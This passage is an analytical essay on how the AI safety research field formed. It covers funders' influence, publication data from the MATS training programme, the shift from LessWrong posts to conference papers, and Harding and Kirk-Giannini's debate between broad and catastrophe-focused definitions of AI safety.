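The order in which funders arrive affects what a field inherits, because a funder that pays before the field exists can choose who starts it. Open Philanthropy had chosen effective altruists as its peers. By the time governments got involved, evaluators were already at work, several of them from the founders' network. Governments may still change the field, much as federal commissions changed bioethics once they became its main customer. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which has since focused more on cyberattacks.

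Interpretability seems to have the most papers relative to its grants, with about 37 times as many preprints as one would expect from its roughly $1 million, given the field's average. However, the genealogy counts only grants, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much of the best-known work and paid for it themselves. In governance, the gap between money and papers may instead reflect uncounted work, because policy researchers often write reports and brief officials without posting a preprint.

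Training programmes can also redirect research. The organisers of MATS changed their minds about which subjects to offer, and for the winter 2025 programme of about 80 beginners they reduced the share of interpretability projects and added more on evaluations, oversight and control. A founding agenda could disappear from the next generation's papers in the same way, without anyone arguing against it.

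### From forum posts to conference papers

MATS also has the best evidence on where new researchers publish. In early to mid-2024, it surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and received 72 responses, a 46% response rate. Of these respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme. The most common type of publication, at 45%, was still a post on LessWrong, the founders' forum, which had opened more than a dozen years earlier.

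Since then, MATS has advertised its paper and citation counts. In 2025, it reported more than 115 preprints with 5,200 citations. By late 2026, it was reporting more than 215 publications with 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of the publications had at least 59 citations each.

These figures can't show whether MATS researchers have moved from forums to formal publishing. Survey respondents reported what kinds of work they had published, while the later totals count papers and apparently exclude forum posts. Someone who writes a paper and summarises it on LessWrong has published in both forms. The total also grows as MATS trains more people, and the unit changed from preprints to publications between the two reports.

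MATS published results by cohort for 106 former fellows from a second survey, in the third quarter of 2025. Across all cohorts, about 64% had published something since the programme and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. Excluding the two most recent cohorts, which had had less time to publish, about 40% had such a paper. Successful fellows were probably more likely to respond, so the true shares may well be lower. Still, a substantial minority now publish at the same conferences as other machine-learning researchers.

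Researchers have career reasons to publish. After the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows told MATS that their publication record and funding were their biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety. Programmes now reward publications as well. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that reviewers' scores for applicants' earlier publications were the strongest single predictor of whether recent fellows went on to publish. MATS recommended keeping a similar criterion for its next round. The analysis can't show whether people without papers would have done good research of another kind, because it measured success by later publications.

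Researchers can publish both conference papers and forum posts, and the older habit of publishing before review has hardly weakened. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes a widespread practice of posting alignment research online quickly and avoiding peer review. Machine-learning researchers also post preprints, so the founders' influence is easier to see in what happens after a paper is posted. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, nine of ten alignment papers discussed their own limitations, but none included independent verification. That fits a culture that values candour about uncertainty more than outside checks. But the pilot covered only ten papers, relied on one assessor, and made no comparison with papers from other fields.

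### Whether the field still defines itself as its founders did

A founding culture can also persist in what people count as part of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes the definition people give when asked from the one that guides what they do. Many researchers would accept what the paper calls the Safety Conception, which counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That definition covers work on biased hiring software as much as work on superintelligence.

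In practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, many researchers follow the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to disasters that future systems could cause. Their evidence is how organisations and prominent papers describe the subject. The Alignment Forum, for instance, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini selected these quotations, several of them from the founders' own institutions, so the quotations show that the old definition survives but not how many people share it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already described the subject more broadly in 2016, as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design.

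The conference papers show a boundary between AI safety and AI ethics more clearly than they show a shared fear. In *Whose Safety?*, the categories for AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk contain only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%. Yet only three of 254 papers about race, from either field, described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others showed that filters meant to make language models less toxic worked badly for speakers of African American English, but presented this harm from a safety measure as a question of ethics. The founders' priorities may therefore have more influence on what researchers leave out of AI safety than on what they study within it. Ethics researchers also help maintain the boundary, since they have their own conferences and some distrust the safety label.

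Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad definition is better because it explains why the existing work belongs together. Research on interpretability or on resisting attacks applies to small harms as well as large ones, and a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. They also expect the broad definition to reduce harm more effectively, since funders and governments would compare projects by how much good they do. Under the narrow definition, two teams could run the same experiment and only the team that mentioned future catastrophe would count as doing safety research.

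Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer two objections. The first is that the definition is so broad that it excludes nothing. They reply that it excludes work on whether an AI system's power is legitimate, on justice for people the system has already harmed, and on how AI could improve life. The second is that catastrophic risks would receive less attention. They reply that work on these risks would keep its priority if it prevents the most harm, though they suspect it doesn't.

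That reply works only if a field can compare projects on their merits. Fields also favour work whose results are easy to measure, and the two philosophers point out that research on existing systems is easier to assess. In a broad field, work on a danger that hasn't happened yet could be neglected because nobody can show results, even if it matters most. Specialisation can also be efficient. Cancer researchers save no fewer lives by leaving heart disease to cardiologists. A separate field for catastrophic risk might be justified in the same way, provided its members don't also decide for everyone else which AI harms governments should take seriously.
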